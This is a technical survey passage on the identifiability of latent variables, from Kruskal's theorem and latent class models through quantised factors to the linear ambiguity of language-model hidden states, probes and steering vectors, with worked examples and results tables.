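A 1977 theorem by Joseph Kruskal extends this to more classes and more possible answers. Each of three observed variables has a matrix containing the probabilities of its values, with one column per class. *Partial Identifiability of Restricted Latent Class Models* (2018) defines the Kruskal rank of a matrix as the largest number *k* such that every set of *k* columns is linearly independent. If the three Kruskal ranks add up to at least 2*r* + 2, where *r* is the number of classes, the data determine the classes up to their order. At the clinic there are two classes and each rank is 2, so the sum is 6, which equals 2*r* + 2.

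*Identifiability of Parameters in Latent Structure Models with Many Observed Variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) applies the theorem to more than three observed variables by sorting them into three groups and treating each group as one variable. With eight classes, seven yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the parameters for almost all parameter values. The questions split into two groups of three, with eight possible answer patterns each, and a third group containing the remaining question. This fits the special case in *Parameter identifiability of discrete Bayesian networks with hidden variables* (2014), where two of the three observed variables have at least as many states as the hidden one.

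"Almost all" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so parameters drawn at random from a continuous distribution have zero probability of being among them. In the clinic example, one exception occurs when the third test's result is independent of infection. The covariances *c*₁₃ and *c*₂₃ are then zero, and the formula above divides by zero. Allman and colleagues consider generic identifiability sufficient for most data analysis. In finite samples, though, a test that is only slightly related to infection causes nearly as much trouble as an unrelated one.

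A model can have fewer parameters than the data have independent probabilities and still not be identifiable. Allman and colleagues cite an example by Leo Goodman with three classes and four yes-or-no questions. It has 14 parameters, and the answers have 15 independent probabilities. However, the distributions that the model can produce form a set of only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many parameter values fit equally well. Adding a fifth question removes this ambiguity for almost all parameter values, because the questions can then be split into groups of two, two and one, with Kruskal ranks of 3, 3 and 2.

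Swapped labels are mostly harmless, but Allman and colleagues warn that they can cause major problems in Bayesian analysis. If the prior treats both classes alike, each labelling gets equal weight in the posterior. The average estimated share is then 50 per cent for both classes, whatever their true shares are.

### Classes that do not exist

Kruskal's theorem takes the number of classes as given. If an analyst fits too many classes, the solution is no longer unique. For example, a model with three classes can split the uninfected patients, in any proportion, into two classes with the same distribution of test results.

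A more serious problem is that a latent-class model can fit perfectly when there are no classes. Suppose people's abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a person with ability *a* answers each of three questions correctly with probability *a*. A model with two equally large classes, whose members answer each question correctly with probabilities of about 79 and 21 per cent, reproduces the frequency of every answer pattern exactly. For example, both models predict that 25 per cent of people answer all three questions correctly. By Kruskal's theorem, no other two classes fit, so every analyst who fitted a two-class model would find these same classes, even though the population isn't divided into classes.

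A fourth question reveals the error, but the discrepancy is small. The two classes predict that 19.4 per cent of people will answer all four correctly, and 20 per cent do. The analyst could then add a third class. Three classes reproduce the answers to five questions exactly, and the solution is again unique up to the order of the classes. Agreement among analysts is therefore not evidence that the classes are real.

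### Several hidden skills

Educational researchers often model a pupil as having or lacking each of several skills. With *K* binary skills there are 2*ᴷ* joint states, which we can treat as the classes of a single hidden variable. We can then use Kruskal's theorem to recover the states up to a permutation. To recover the skills themselves, we also need to use the fact that most questions depend on only some of them.

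*Blessing of Dependence* (2022) proves that three questions per skill, each depending only on that skill, identify the model up to the order of the skills. If researchers know which skills each question requires, this can also fix the labels. In this setting, *Partial Identifiability of Restricted Latent Class Models* gives conditions under which two joint states can be swapped only if pupils in both should ideally succeed on exactly the same questions. For instance, if every question required both addition and subtraction, pupils with only one of these skills might be interchangeable with pupils who have neither.

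Lee and Gu (2025), in *Deep Discrete Encoders*, stack several layers of binary latents, with each layer smaller than the one below it. The probability that a latent equals 1 is a logistic function of a weighted sum of the latents in the layer above. The observations at the bottom can be yes-or-no answers, counts or continuous measurements. The model is identifiable up to the order of the variables in each layer if, for every latent, at least three variables in the layer below depend on it alone. A weaker condition, which allows these variables to depend on other latents too, is enough for almost all parameter values.

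The proof works upwards from the data. The observations determine the joint distribution of the lowest hidden layer, up to relabelling. That layer can then be treated as observed, and the same argument applies to the next one.

Replacing a latent *A* by 1 − *A* would also preserve the fit if the signs of its weights were reversed and the constants adjusted. Lee and Gu exclude this by requiring the weights of each latent to have a positive sum, which in nearly all cases is only a convention about which state to call 1. The sizes of the weights are then also determined, because a variable that must be 0 or 1 cannot be rescaled.

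In practice, recovery gets much harder in the higher layers. In simulations with five hidden layers and 16,000 samples, Lee and Gu's method correctly identified the presence or absence of every link between the data and the lowest hidden layer. It was 92 per cent accurate for the third set of links, counting up from the data, and 64 per cent accurate for the fifth. That last figure was only slightly higher than the 60 per cent it reached for the same links with 500 samples.

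The theorems assume that the number of latents in each layer is known. When it is unknown, Lee and Gu estimate it from the largest relative drop between successive singular values of the denoised data matrix. In their simulations, this estimate was almost always right with more than 4,000 samples. They also applied the model to 5,883 messages from online newsgroups, using eight binary topics and two broader ones above them. They named the topics themselves, choosing names such as "sports" after looking at typical words and at newsgroup labels that were not used to fit the model.

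### Causal links between binary variables

Zhang and colleagues add causal relations between the binary latents and recover them without interventions, labels or multiple environments. They require each observed variable to respond more strongly when all its latent causes are present than when any is missing. Two further conditions concern the pattern of dependence:

- Two separate sets of *K* observed variables must each contain one variable for every latent, though these variables may depend on other latents too. Every latent must also affect at least one of the remaining observed variables.
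- The observed variables that depend on one latent must never include all those that depend on another.

For almost all parameter values, the latents are then identifiable up to their order. The proof starts with Kruskal's theorem, which leaves (2*ᴷ*)! permutations of the joint states. The pattern of dependence reduces these to the *K*! × 2*ᴷ* relabellings that keep the variables separate, and the requirement about stronger responses rules out swapping 0 and 1.

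Discrete latents are identified mostly through the pattern of dependence, which plays a similar role to structural sparsity for continuous latents. Two linked variables allow the same joint distributions whichever one is the cause, so the data determine the direction of a link in the resulting causal graph only when the rest of the graph excludes the alternative.

### A blend of two skills

Zhang and colleagues use an example with four binary latents and twelve yes-or-no items to show that their last condition is necessary. We can think of the latents as algebra, fractions, geometry and statistics. Three questions test algebra alone, three test fractions alone, three test statistics alone, and three require both algebra and geometry. No question tests geometry alone, so every question that depends on geometry also depends on algebra.

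Suppose pupils solve each mixed question with these probabilities:

| Algebra | Geometry | Chance of success | Algebra in the rival model | Third variable in the rival model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 20% | 0 | 1 |
| No | Yes | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 30% | 1 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | 90% | 1 | 1 |

The rival model exchanges 0 and 1 in the geometry variable, but only for pupils without algebra. The changed variable therefore equals 1 if a pupil has both skills or neither. If the rival model also reassigns the success probabilities and the shares of pupils to match, it predicts exactly the same answers to all twelve questions. It also meets the requirement about stronger responses, because pupils with a 1 for both variables still do best.

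This exchange is one of the 21 trillion permutations of the 16 joint states, but not one of the 384 that keep the variables separate. It is the discrete counterpart of the radius-dependent rotation, and it works for a wide range of success probabilities.

The exchange can also create a false causal link. Suppose 70 per cent of pupils know geometry, whether or not they know algebra. The rival's third variable equals 1 for 70 per cent of pupils with algebra but only 30 per cent of those without, so the rival must include a link between two skills that are independent. One more question on geometry alone would rule out this rival, because pupils with neither skill would do worse on it than pupils with both.

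Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 simulated images of a seesaw with up to two balls on one side. When both were present, a third ball on the other side usually rose, which usually revealed a fourth ball behind it. Given only the black-and-white pixels and the number of latents, the method recovered the correct causal graph, even though the images violated one of the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires every joint state of the latents to be possible, but the fourth ball was never visible while the third was down.

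Yes-or-no data are much harder to learn from than continuous measurements. In simulations with 13 latents, 39 observed variables and 7,000 samples, the estimated graph differed from the true 81-link graph by about 14 links with yes-or-no data and by one with normally distributed measurements. Zhang and colleagues leave estimating the number of latents to future work.

### Hidden clusters behind a continuous latent

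A discrete variable can also help identify continuous ones. *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the latent vector follows a mixture of normal distributions, so each observation belongs to a hidden cluster. It also assumes that the decoder is piecewise affine, as in networks with ReLU activations. Wu's theorem, mentioned at the start, relies on similar assumptions.

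The assumptions of a piecewise affine decoder and a mixture of normals over the latents each exclude distortions that the other would allow. A model that stores the cube of a latent needs a decoder that takes cube roots, and such a decoder is not piecewise affine. A model that doubles all the positive values of a latent can have a piecewise affine decoder, but the doubling halves the density just to the right of zero. The density then jumps at zero, so it cannot be a mixture of normals.

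The proof uses a small region of the data where each observation comes from a single latent vector and the decoder is affine. In that region, the density of the observations is that of an affinely transformed mixture of normals. Such densities are analytic, so their values in any small region determine their values everywhere. The density there therefore determines the whole mixture, and any two models that fit the data must have latent distributions related by an affine map. If the decoder is also continuous and injective everywhere, the data also determine the decoder up to an affine map.

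Without the requirement that some observations come from exactly one latent value, the latents may not be identifiable up to an affine map. For example, suppose the decoder returns the absolute value of a single latent. Three equally large clusters centred at −2, −1 and 3 then produce the same data as clusters centred at −2, 1 and 3, but no affine map turns one set of centres into the other.

Suppose the coordinates are also independent within each cluster, and for some pair of clusters, the ratio of the variances is different for every coordinate. Then only the order of the coordinates and the scale and zero point of each remain undetermined. As with the two datasets of Gaussian sources, the unequal change in variance reveals any rotation, but this result doesn't require knowing which observations belong to which cluster, or how many clusters there are.

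These exact guarantees are fragile. Mixtures of normals with enough components can approximate any distribution, and piecewise affine networks can approximate cube roots, so models that satisfy the assumptions can approximate both models A and B of the disc as closely as we like. These approximations are distinguishable from data in theory, but their differences are too small to detect in a real sample. Kivva and colleagues acknowledge that real processes may not be piecewise affine, and leave the question of finite samples open.

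They also trained a related autoencoder ten times on images of handwritten digits. The mean correlation between the latents of different runs was about 0.7 when coordinates were compared directly, and above 0.9 after linear alignment. This is evidence of statistical identifiability up to a linear map, but not of structural identifiability.

### Jumps in the density

The methods so far assume either discrete latents or a restricted decoder. In *On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors*, Barin-Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues (2023) allow continuous latents and any diffeomorphism as the mixing function, but they recover only a coarse version of each latent, such as whether it is low, medium or high.

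Identifiability results for quantised latent variables rely on sudden jumps in the latent density. Suppose the disc is twice as likely to appear at any given point between 2 and 4 cm as at one between 1 and 2 cm. The density of the position is then 0.2 per centimetre below 2 cm and 0.4 above it. In Model B, which stores the cube of the position, the density jumps from 0.017 to 0.033 at the value 8. This value corresponds to the same disc position in the images, 2 cm, and the density still doubles there.

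A smooth change of coordinates multiplies the density by a factor that varies continuously and is never zero, so it can create or remove peaks but not jumps.

With several latents, jumps can also separate the coordinates. Suppose the density jumps at a position of 2 cm for every brightness, and at a brightness of 0.5 for every position. These jumps form a vertical and a horizontal line that divide the plane of latent values into four cells. The mixing function may bend these lines, but an encoder can be trained to make them straight and parallel to the axes again. According to the theorem, every encoder that succeeds produces the same cells as the true latents, up to the order of the axes and the direction of each one.

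The proof reconstructs the grid from the way its lines cross. Lines for the same latent never cross, while lines for different latents do. A smooth invertible map preserves both facts, so the crossings show which lines belong to the same latent. A line that separates two others still separates them after the map, so the order of the cells along each axis is preserved, up to reversal. The cells therefore form an ordinal scale, unlike the classes of a latent-class model. However finely the grid divides *d* latents, only *d*! × 2*ᵈ* versions of it are possible, because the latents can be reordered and each axis can be reversed.

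The latents may be dependent, but the theorem makes several demands on their density:

- The region of possible latent values must be connected.
- Each latent needs at least one jump that occurs at the same value whatever the other latents are.
- There must be no other jumps.
- Each axis must have a line that crosses all the lines of the other axes, and these main lines must meet at a single point.

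Inside a cell, even the coordinates cannot be separated. A smooth swirl confined to one cell mixes position with brightness there without moving any boundary, much like the swirl that Ghosh and colleagues used against independent support.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues suggest that such jumps occur in nature, for example because people and objects are usually upright or lying down and rarely tilted at 45 degrees. In a NASA catalogue of planets outside the solar system, they found steep changes in probability density that roughly form a grid in two of the listed properties. But these changes are slopes in a density estimated from finite data, and the theorem requires true jumps. A smooth map can flatten any slope, or create a steep one by stretching the coordinate abruptly.

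### Training an encoder to find the jumps

The original experiment used only linear mixing. *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (Barin Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) develops a training method called Cliff for nonlinear mixing. Cliff estimates the density of the learned coordinates from each batch of data and adds three terms to the training objective. The first rewards densities whose steep changes are concentrated at a few values. The second rewards steep changes that stay in the same place when the other coordinates vary. The third keeps each coordinate spread out, since otherwise the encoder could create a steep change by collapsing all of a coordinate's values to a point.

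| Data | Score, out of 100 | Cliff | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic latents | Mean correlation | 94.1 | Independent support: 91.6 |
| Images of two balls | Mean rank correlation | 71.1 | Independent support: 60.5; additive decoder: 37.8 |
| Rendered 3D shapes | Disentanglement | 80.3 | Factorised support: 70.6; β-VAE: 69.7 |

Wang and Jordan's independent-support method and the factorised-support method both encourage the latent values to fill a box. The β-VAE is a variational autoencoder with a stronger penalty on its latent distribution.

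In the first two experiments, the latents had jumps by design. In the third, the true factors took only evenly spaced values, so any steep changes came from how the method smoothed the density. The settings for the 3D shapes were also chosen by their disentanglement scores, which require the true factors. None of the scores directly measures whether observations end up in the correct cells, which is what the theorem guarantees. The results support Cliff as a way of separating factors, but are weak evidence that it finds natural boundaries. Because Cliff rewards steep changes, it could also produce them by stretching a smooth density.

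### Codebooks

Many image models use discrete latents without any search for natural boundaries. A vector-quantised autoencoder replaces the encoder's output with the nearest entry in a learned list of vectors, called a codebook, and passes only that entry to the decoder. A related method, finite scalar quantisation, rounds each coordinate to one of a few fixed values. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that vector quantisation has been very successful in image generation, but that this line of work lacked an identifiability theory for the quantised factors.

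The cells produced by rounding a coordinate depend on the coordinate's arbitrary scale. Suppose we divide the range of each model's position coordinate into three equal parts, with the disc again spread evenly between 1 and 4 cm. In Model A, the boundaries are at 2 and 3 cm. Model B's coordinate runs from 1 to 64, so its boundaries are at 22 and 43, which correspond to 2.80 and 3.50 cm. A disc at 2.5 cm is in the middle cell of Model A and the lowest cell of Model B. Relabelling the cells doesn't fix this, because the cells contain different images.

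If every cell held the same number of images, the boundaries would be at 2 and 3 cm in both models. But the boundaries would move if the program started drawing more discs on the right, even though nothing about the discs had changed.

A learned codebook usually places its boundaries where they reduce the error in the reconstructed images. This makes the boundaries less arbitrary, but they still depend on how the error is measured, and the best choice may not be unique. Suppose a model with four codes is trained on pictures of an arrow that points in every direction equally often, and the error depends only on the angle between the true and reconstructed arrows. The best codebook divides the circle into quarters, which can start at any angle. One training run might put the boundaries at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and another at 30, 120, 210 and 300. Both partitions have the same error, and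 relabelling the codes can't turn one into the other.

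## Hidden states of language models

Language models take in and produce discrete tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but they compute with continuous vectors. Each layer produces one such vector, called a hidden state, for every token. Researchers train classifiers on hidden states to find out what a model represents, and they add vectors to hidden states to change its behaviour.

The last hidden state is the easiest to analyse, because only one step separates it from the prediction. Let *f*(*x*) be the last hidden state after a text *x*, and let *g*(*y*) be the unembedding of token *y*, a vector of learned weights. The probability that *y* comes next is

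*p*(*y* | *x*) = exp[*f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*)] / Σ exp[*f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*′)],

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The inner product *f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*) is the token's logit.

Since the prediction depends only on inner products, an invertible matrix *M* can change both kinds of vector without changing any probability. If *f*′(*x*) = *Mf*(*x*) and *g*′(*y*) = *M*⁻ᵀ*g*(*y*), where *M*⁻ᵀ is the inverse of the transpose, then

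*f*′(*x*) · *g*′(*y*) = *f*(*x*)ᵀ*M*ᵀ*M*⁻ᵀ*g*(*y*) = *f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*).

Adding the same vector to every unembedding changes nothing either, because it shifts all the logits for a text by the same amount.

### Cosine similarity can change sign

Suppose the vocabulary is "yes", "no" and "maybe", with unembeddings (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Let *M* have the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). The second model's unembeddings are then (2, −2), (−1, 2) and (0, 0).

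| Text | Hidden state, first model | Hidden state, second model | "Yes" in both | "No" in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | 79% | 11% |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 21% | 58% |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | (−1, 0) | 4% | 71% |

Researchers often compare texts by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their hidden states. For texts 2 and 3, it is 0.71 in the first model and −0.71 in the second. For texts 1 and 2, it is 0 in the first model and 0.95 in the second. Nobody could detect these differences from the models' predictions.

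A single coordinate carries less information here than under a coordinate-wise ambiguity, which preserves the order of its values up to reversal. On the second coordinate, texts 2 and 3 share the highest value in the first model. In the second model, texts 1 and 2 share the highest value, and text 3 has the lowest. The matrix has mixed the coordinates, so it preserves neither the order of the texts nor the equality of two texts' values. But because the matrix acts linearly, equal differences between whole vectors remain equal.

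### When a matrix is the only ambiguity

Roeder, Metz and Kingma proved in 2021 that, under a diversity condition, a language model's next-token probabilities determine its hidden states up to an invertible linear transformation. The condition requires that the hidden states of all texts span all *d* dimensions of the space, and that the differences *g*(*y*) − *g*(*y*₀) between each token's unembedding and that of a reference token *y*₀ do too. If one model satisfies this condition, and another model with the same *d* gives the same next-token probabilities after every text, then an invertible matrix maps the first model's hidden states to the second's, and the inverse transpose of that matrix maps the first model's unembedding differences to the second's.

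The proof is short. The logarithm of *p*(*y* | *x*)/*p*(*y*₀ | *x*) equals *f*(*x*) · [*g*(*y*) − *g*(*y*₀)], so the two models must agree on all these inner products. Choose *d* tokens whose differences are linearly independent, and make these differences the columns of a matrix *L*. Let *L*′ contain the second model's differences for the same tokens. Then *L*ᵀ*f*(*x*) = *L*′ᵀ*f*′(*x*), and therefore

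*f*(*x*) = *L*⁻ᵀ*L*′ᵀ*f*′(*x*),

with the same matrix for every text. Since the vectors *f*(*x*) span the whole space, this matrix is invertible.

The condition requires more tokens than dimensions. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) consider the condition easily satisfied, because GPT-2, an early language model, has about 50,000 tokens and around a thousand dimensions.

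Without diversity, part of the hidden state can be arbitrary. Suppose the states in the example had a third coordinate, and every unembedding were zero there. The model could store the length of the text in that coordinate, or the cube of the length, or random numbers, and its predictions would stay the same. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to this case and to models with different numbers of dimensions. It first projects away the components that don't affect the inner products. Two models make identical predictions exactly when their remaining components have the same number of dimensions and are related by compatible invertible linear maps.

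### Properties that hold in all equivalent models or in none

Many researchers have found that language models represent relations linearly. For example, take any text *s* and append the question *q*, "What is the written language?" Relational linearity means that a single matrix *A* and a single vector *a* predict the hidden state after the question from the hidden state before it:

*f*(*s* followed by *q*) = *Af*(*s*) + *a*, for every text *s*.

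Under diversity, if this holds in one model, it holds in every model that makes the same predictions. Multiplying both sides by *M* gives

*f*′(*s* followed by *q*) = (*MAM*⁻¹)*f*′(*s*) + *Ma*,

so the second model has the same property with a different matrix. Marconato and colleagues prove a more general version without diversity, in which the equation need hold only for the directions relevant to the answers. The property must then depend only on components of the hidden state that affect the predictions.

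The difference between the unembeddings of "easy" and "easiest" is often parallel to the difference between those of "lucky" and "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues show that, within the components that affect the predictions, the differences are parallel exactly when the log-ratio of the first pair's probabilities is the same multiple of the second pair's for every text. Equivalent models therefore agree on whether the differences are parallel within these components, but may disagree outside them. Yet plots of trained models usually show parallel differences even with the irrelevant components included. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the models may satisfy diversity, or that training favours some of the equivalent solutions.

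All of this concerns models with the same vocabulary and exactly the same predictions, and it doesn't imply that every language model represents a given relation linearly. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) tested for linear representation in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, using Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Gemma-2 with 2 billion. They asked each model about thousands of sentences, for instance whether a sentence was in the past, present or future tense. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the model's own answers from its hidden state for the sentence alone.

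At the last layer, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the classifier's and the model's answers about tense was about 0.02 for Llama and 0.23 for Gemma. In identifying which of 20 languages a sentence was in, the classifier matched Llama's answers with an F1 score of 0.98 at a middle layer, but Gemma's with only 0.62. (F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.) Classifiers trained on shuffled hidden states scored 0.05 for Llama and 0.13 for Gemma.

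A good match can also be trivial. Gemma gave nearly the same answer whenever it was asked whether a sentence was subjective, so a classifier could match its answers closely while ignoring the hidden state. Valer and colleagues therefore also measured how much each model's answers varied. They put the instructions before the sentence rather than after it, so their test is a variant of the property in the theorem.

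### Nearly equal predictions

Two training runs never produce exactly the same probabilities, so the theorem is useful in practice only if nearly equal predictions imply nearly equivalent hidden states. Whether they do depends on how we measure the difference between predictions.

Language models learn by minimising a loss that equals, up to a constant, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small while their hidden states are far from linearly related. A small version of their construction has four tokens, A, B, C and D. In the first model, the tokens' unembeddings have length ρ and point to 12, 3, 6 and 9 o'clock, respectively. There are four equally common texts, each with a different most likely next token. Each text's hidden state has length 1 and points in the same direction as that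 token's unembedding. The second model swaps the unembeddings of B and C, and also swaps the hidden states of the two corresponding texts.

The hidden states for A and C point in opposite directions in the first model but are at right angles in the second. No matrix can do this, because it always sends opposite vectors to opposite vectors. Yet the predictions become more alike as the unembeddings get longer:

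| Length ρ of the unembeddings | Probability of the favoured token | KL divergence | Logit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 0.12 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 98.7% | 0.03 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 99.99% | 0.0005 | 14.1 |

The models differ only in which of the other tokens is least likely. As those tokens become rarer, this difference has less effect on the KL divergence. Similarly, Nielsen and colleagues found that some image classifiers they trained on the same data performed about equally well but had substantially different representations.

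The last column of the table shows a measure that does reveal the difference. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, shift each text's logits so that they average zero, and define the logit distance *D* as the root mean square distance between two models' vectors of logits. They prove that

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − *D*²/(*d*μ).

The mean canonical correlation is 1 if the two models' hidden states are linearly related. The number μ is the smallest variance of the first model's logits along any of the *d* directions in which they vary. A small logit distance therefore guarantees similar representations, unless the logits hardly vary in one of these directions. In the example with four tokens, the bound is 0 for every ρ and gives no guarantee, however small the KL divergence becomes. The actual mean canonical correlation in this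 example is 0.5.

KL divergence can bound the logit distance if no token's probability falls below some τ, but the bound is too weak to be useful. The bound is the divergence multiplied by 4(ln τ)²/τ. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million.

The choice of measure matters when a small model, the student, learns to imitate a larger one, the teacher. In one experiment, the teachers learned to recognise 33 classes of bird in synthetic images, along with attributes such as the colour of the crest. The students had only the teacher's predictions to learn from. Nielsen and colleagues then trained linear classifiers to read the attributes from the hidden states:

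| Model | Accuracy on bird classes | Accuracy on attributes | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student trained on squared logit distance | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

Random guessing would score 0.03 on the attributes. The student trained on KL divergence classified birds slightly better than its teacher but lost almost all the linearly readable information about attributes. Matching logits has a drawback too, because the student copies the teacher's logits for very unlikely classes, which may be noise. The experiments covered only synthetic data and images, so they don't measure how large these effects are in language models.

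### Intermediate layers and separate training runs

The theorem about matrices does not apply to earlier layers, because the rest of the network processes their hidden states nonlinearly. Nelson and colleagues prove a weaker result for those layers. Suppose two runs produce the same outputs, and the part of each network after the chosen layer changes distances between nearby hidden states by a factor of at most 1 + *L* in either direction. The two sets of hidden states then match up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error that shrinks to zero as *L* does.

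The argument and the error bound are the same as in their theorem on distance-preserving decoders, so the result is informative only if *L* is tiny. The result also fails if later layers discard information, because distinct hidden states would then lead to the same output. Unlike the theorem on decoders, it assumes nothing about how the data arose and guarantees only agreement between runs.

Nelson and colleagues also measured this agreement by taking pairs of independently trained networks and fitting the best map from one network's representations to the other's. The errors below are average distances after alignment, divided by the largest distance between any two representations. The ICA column shows the error when the axes came from independent component analysis.

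| Pair of networks | Permutation | Rigid map with scaling | Any linear map | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, a small language model | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.175 |
| ResNet-18, an image classifier | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 |

For Pythia, reordering the coordinates alone left the largest error, and a linear map reduced it by 40 per cent. Some reduction was inevitable because linear maps include all rigid maps, which include all permutations. Still, the size of the drop suggests that much of the disagreement between individual coordinates comes from blending. ICA removed only a quarter as much error as the best rigid map, so it did not find a reliable set of shared axes.

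Nelson and colleagues call the language models' linear alignment excellent, but this seems generous. An error of 13 per cent of the largest distance could be a much larger share of the typical distance, and the masked autoencoders came much closer to a linear relationship.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier trained to detect some property from hidden states. A linear probe computes a score *w* · *h* + *b* from a hidden state *h*. If an invertible matrix *M* changes the hidden states to *Mh*, the weights *M*⁻ᵀ*w* give the same scores. So if a linear probe can detect a property in one model, a linear probe can also detect it in any model whose hidden states are related to the first model's by such a matrix, though the weights may differ.

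In the example with "yes", "no" and "maybe", a probe could read the first coordinate of the first model and flag any text that scores above 0.5. The three texts score 1, 0 and −1, so the probe flags only text 1. In the second model, the translated weights (1, −1) produce the same scores. Copying the original weights (1, 0) instead would produce scores of 2, 1 and −1, and the probe would also flag text 2.

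Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, ask which families of probes do not depend on the choice of coordinates. They allow coordinate changes that combine a matrix with a constant shift (affine maps), because a bias in the final layer can absorb the shift. If the family also has finitely many adjustable parameters and contains all weighted sums of its members, it must consist of either all polynomials up to some fixed degree or the zero function alone. Linear probes with a constant term are the degree 1 case.

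Probes that use only a few coordinates do not generally keep their accuracy when the coordinates change. Lee and Kondor tested this on artificial 64-dimensional data with a quadratic target. After each of 20 random affine changes of coordinates, they could convert a full quadratic probe so that its predictions stayed the same to within rounding error, which shows that the information was still present. A sparse probe, restricted to the 50 terms that had mattered most in the original coordinates, had an *R*² of −18.3 after the change, meaning that its squared error was about 19 times that of always guessing the average.

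Probes can sometimes be moved between different models by first aligning the hidden states. Lee and Kondor trained 11 probes on Qwen-2.5-7B, ran unlabelled texts through both Qwen and Mistral-7B, and fitted a linear map between the directions that the probes used. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one:

| Property | Qwen-7B, where the probe was trained | Mistral-7B, after alignment | Untrained network, after alignment |
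|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Jailbreaking attempts | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Harmful content | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Sentiment | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| Content for moderation | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.51 |

Most probes kept much of their performance without any labels for Mistral, but the jailbreaking probe lost most of its advantage over chance. AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks texts, so these figures do not show that the probe's threshold also works for Mistral.

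In another test, Lee and Kondor used a different set of eight probes to determine the alignment and left out a probe for privacy violations. That probe scored 0.68 on Mistral with this alignment and 0.93 when they aligned the whole hidden states instead. They prefer the restricted alignment because users can tell from its failures that the original probes do not cover a property. But a score of 0.93 on new labels is a successful transfer and suggests that the two models share more linear structure than the eight probes capture.

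### Steering vectors

A steering vector *v* is a vector that researchers add to a hidden state to change a model's behaviour, for example to make its answers more formal. They usually compute it as the average difference between the hidden states for two contrasting sets of prompts.

A change of coordinates *M* turns a vector *v* into *Mv*, but it turns the weights *w* of a probe into *M*⁻ᵀ*w*. In the first model of the example, adding (1, 0) raises the logit of "yes" by 2 and does not change the logit of "no". In the second model, adding (2, 1) has the same effect, while adding (1, 0) would also lower the logit of "no" by 1.

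A probe direction and a steering direction can therefore be the same in one model and different in an equivalent one. Both are (1, 0) in the first model, so their cosine similarity is 1. In the second model, the probe direction is (1, −1) and the steering direction is (2, 1), so their cosine similarity is 0.32. Their inner product is 1 in both models because it is the amount by which adding the steering vector raises the probe's score.

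A different ambiguity can arise within a single network. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) considers adding a steering vector *v* to a hidden state. It approximates the effect on the logits by *Jv*, where *J* is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the hidden state. If *Jv*₀ = 0 for some nonzero vector *v*₀, then *v* and *v* + *v*₀ have the same effect under this approximation, so one cannot tell from the model's behaviour alone which of them represents a property such as formality.

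The argument is sound if such a *v*₀ exists, but one may not exist. *J* changes from text to text, and the same *v*₀ must have no effect on any text. At the last layer, diversity rules out such a *v*₀ because every direction there affects some probability.

Venkatesh and Kurapath looked for the ambiguity in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, using five traits such as formality and truthfulness. They added a random vector at right angles to the steering vector and had automatic classifiers score the resulting texts. The scores changed by an average of about 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. Researchers conventionally treat changes below 0.2 as negligible.

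This is weak evidence, because the random vectors had length 1 whatever the length of the steering vector. When Venkatesh and Kurapath made the two equally long, adding the random vector moved the logits 54 to 105 per cent as much as steering had. Replacing the steering vector with a random one moved the logits even further, as they point out, but it is also a larger change, because two perpendicular vectors of equal length are √2 times as far apart as either is long. If the network responded equally to every direction, adding the random vector would move the logits 1/√2, or 0.71, times as much as replacing the steering vector with it. The ratios for Qwen were between 0.67 and 0.73, which is no evidence that it ignores any directions. Those for Llama were lower, between 0.47 and 0.68.

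Venkatesh and Kurapath compared steering vectors from two extraction methods. The cosine similarities between the two methods' vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the classifier scores differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. This would show that quite different vectors can have the same effect if both vectors clearly changed the trait. If neither had much effect, the scores would be similar anyway.

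### The objection that activations are observed

Anyone with access to a network can record its hidden states exactly, so a theory of unobserved variables is largely unnecessary for studying a single network. Together, the hidden states and weights support precise claims, such as that adding a certain vector to a hidden state raises the log-odds of "yes" over "maybe" by 2. Such a claim remains true after a change of coordinates if we convert both the vector and the weights.

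Even the length of a hidden state can matter within one network, because many language models divide each hidden state by a measure of its size before the next computation. The ambiguity is in what we can infer from the predictions or the training data, since neither determines which of the equivalent networks training will produce.

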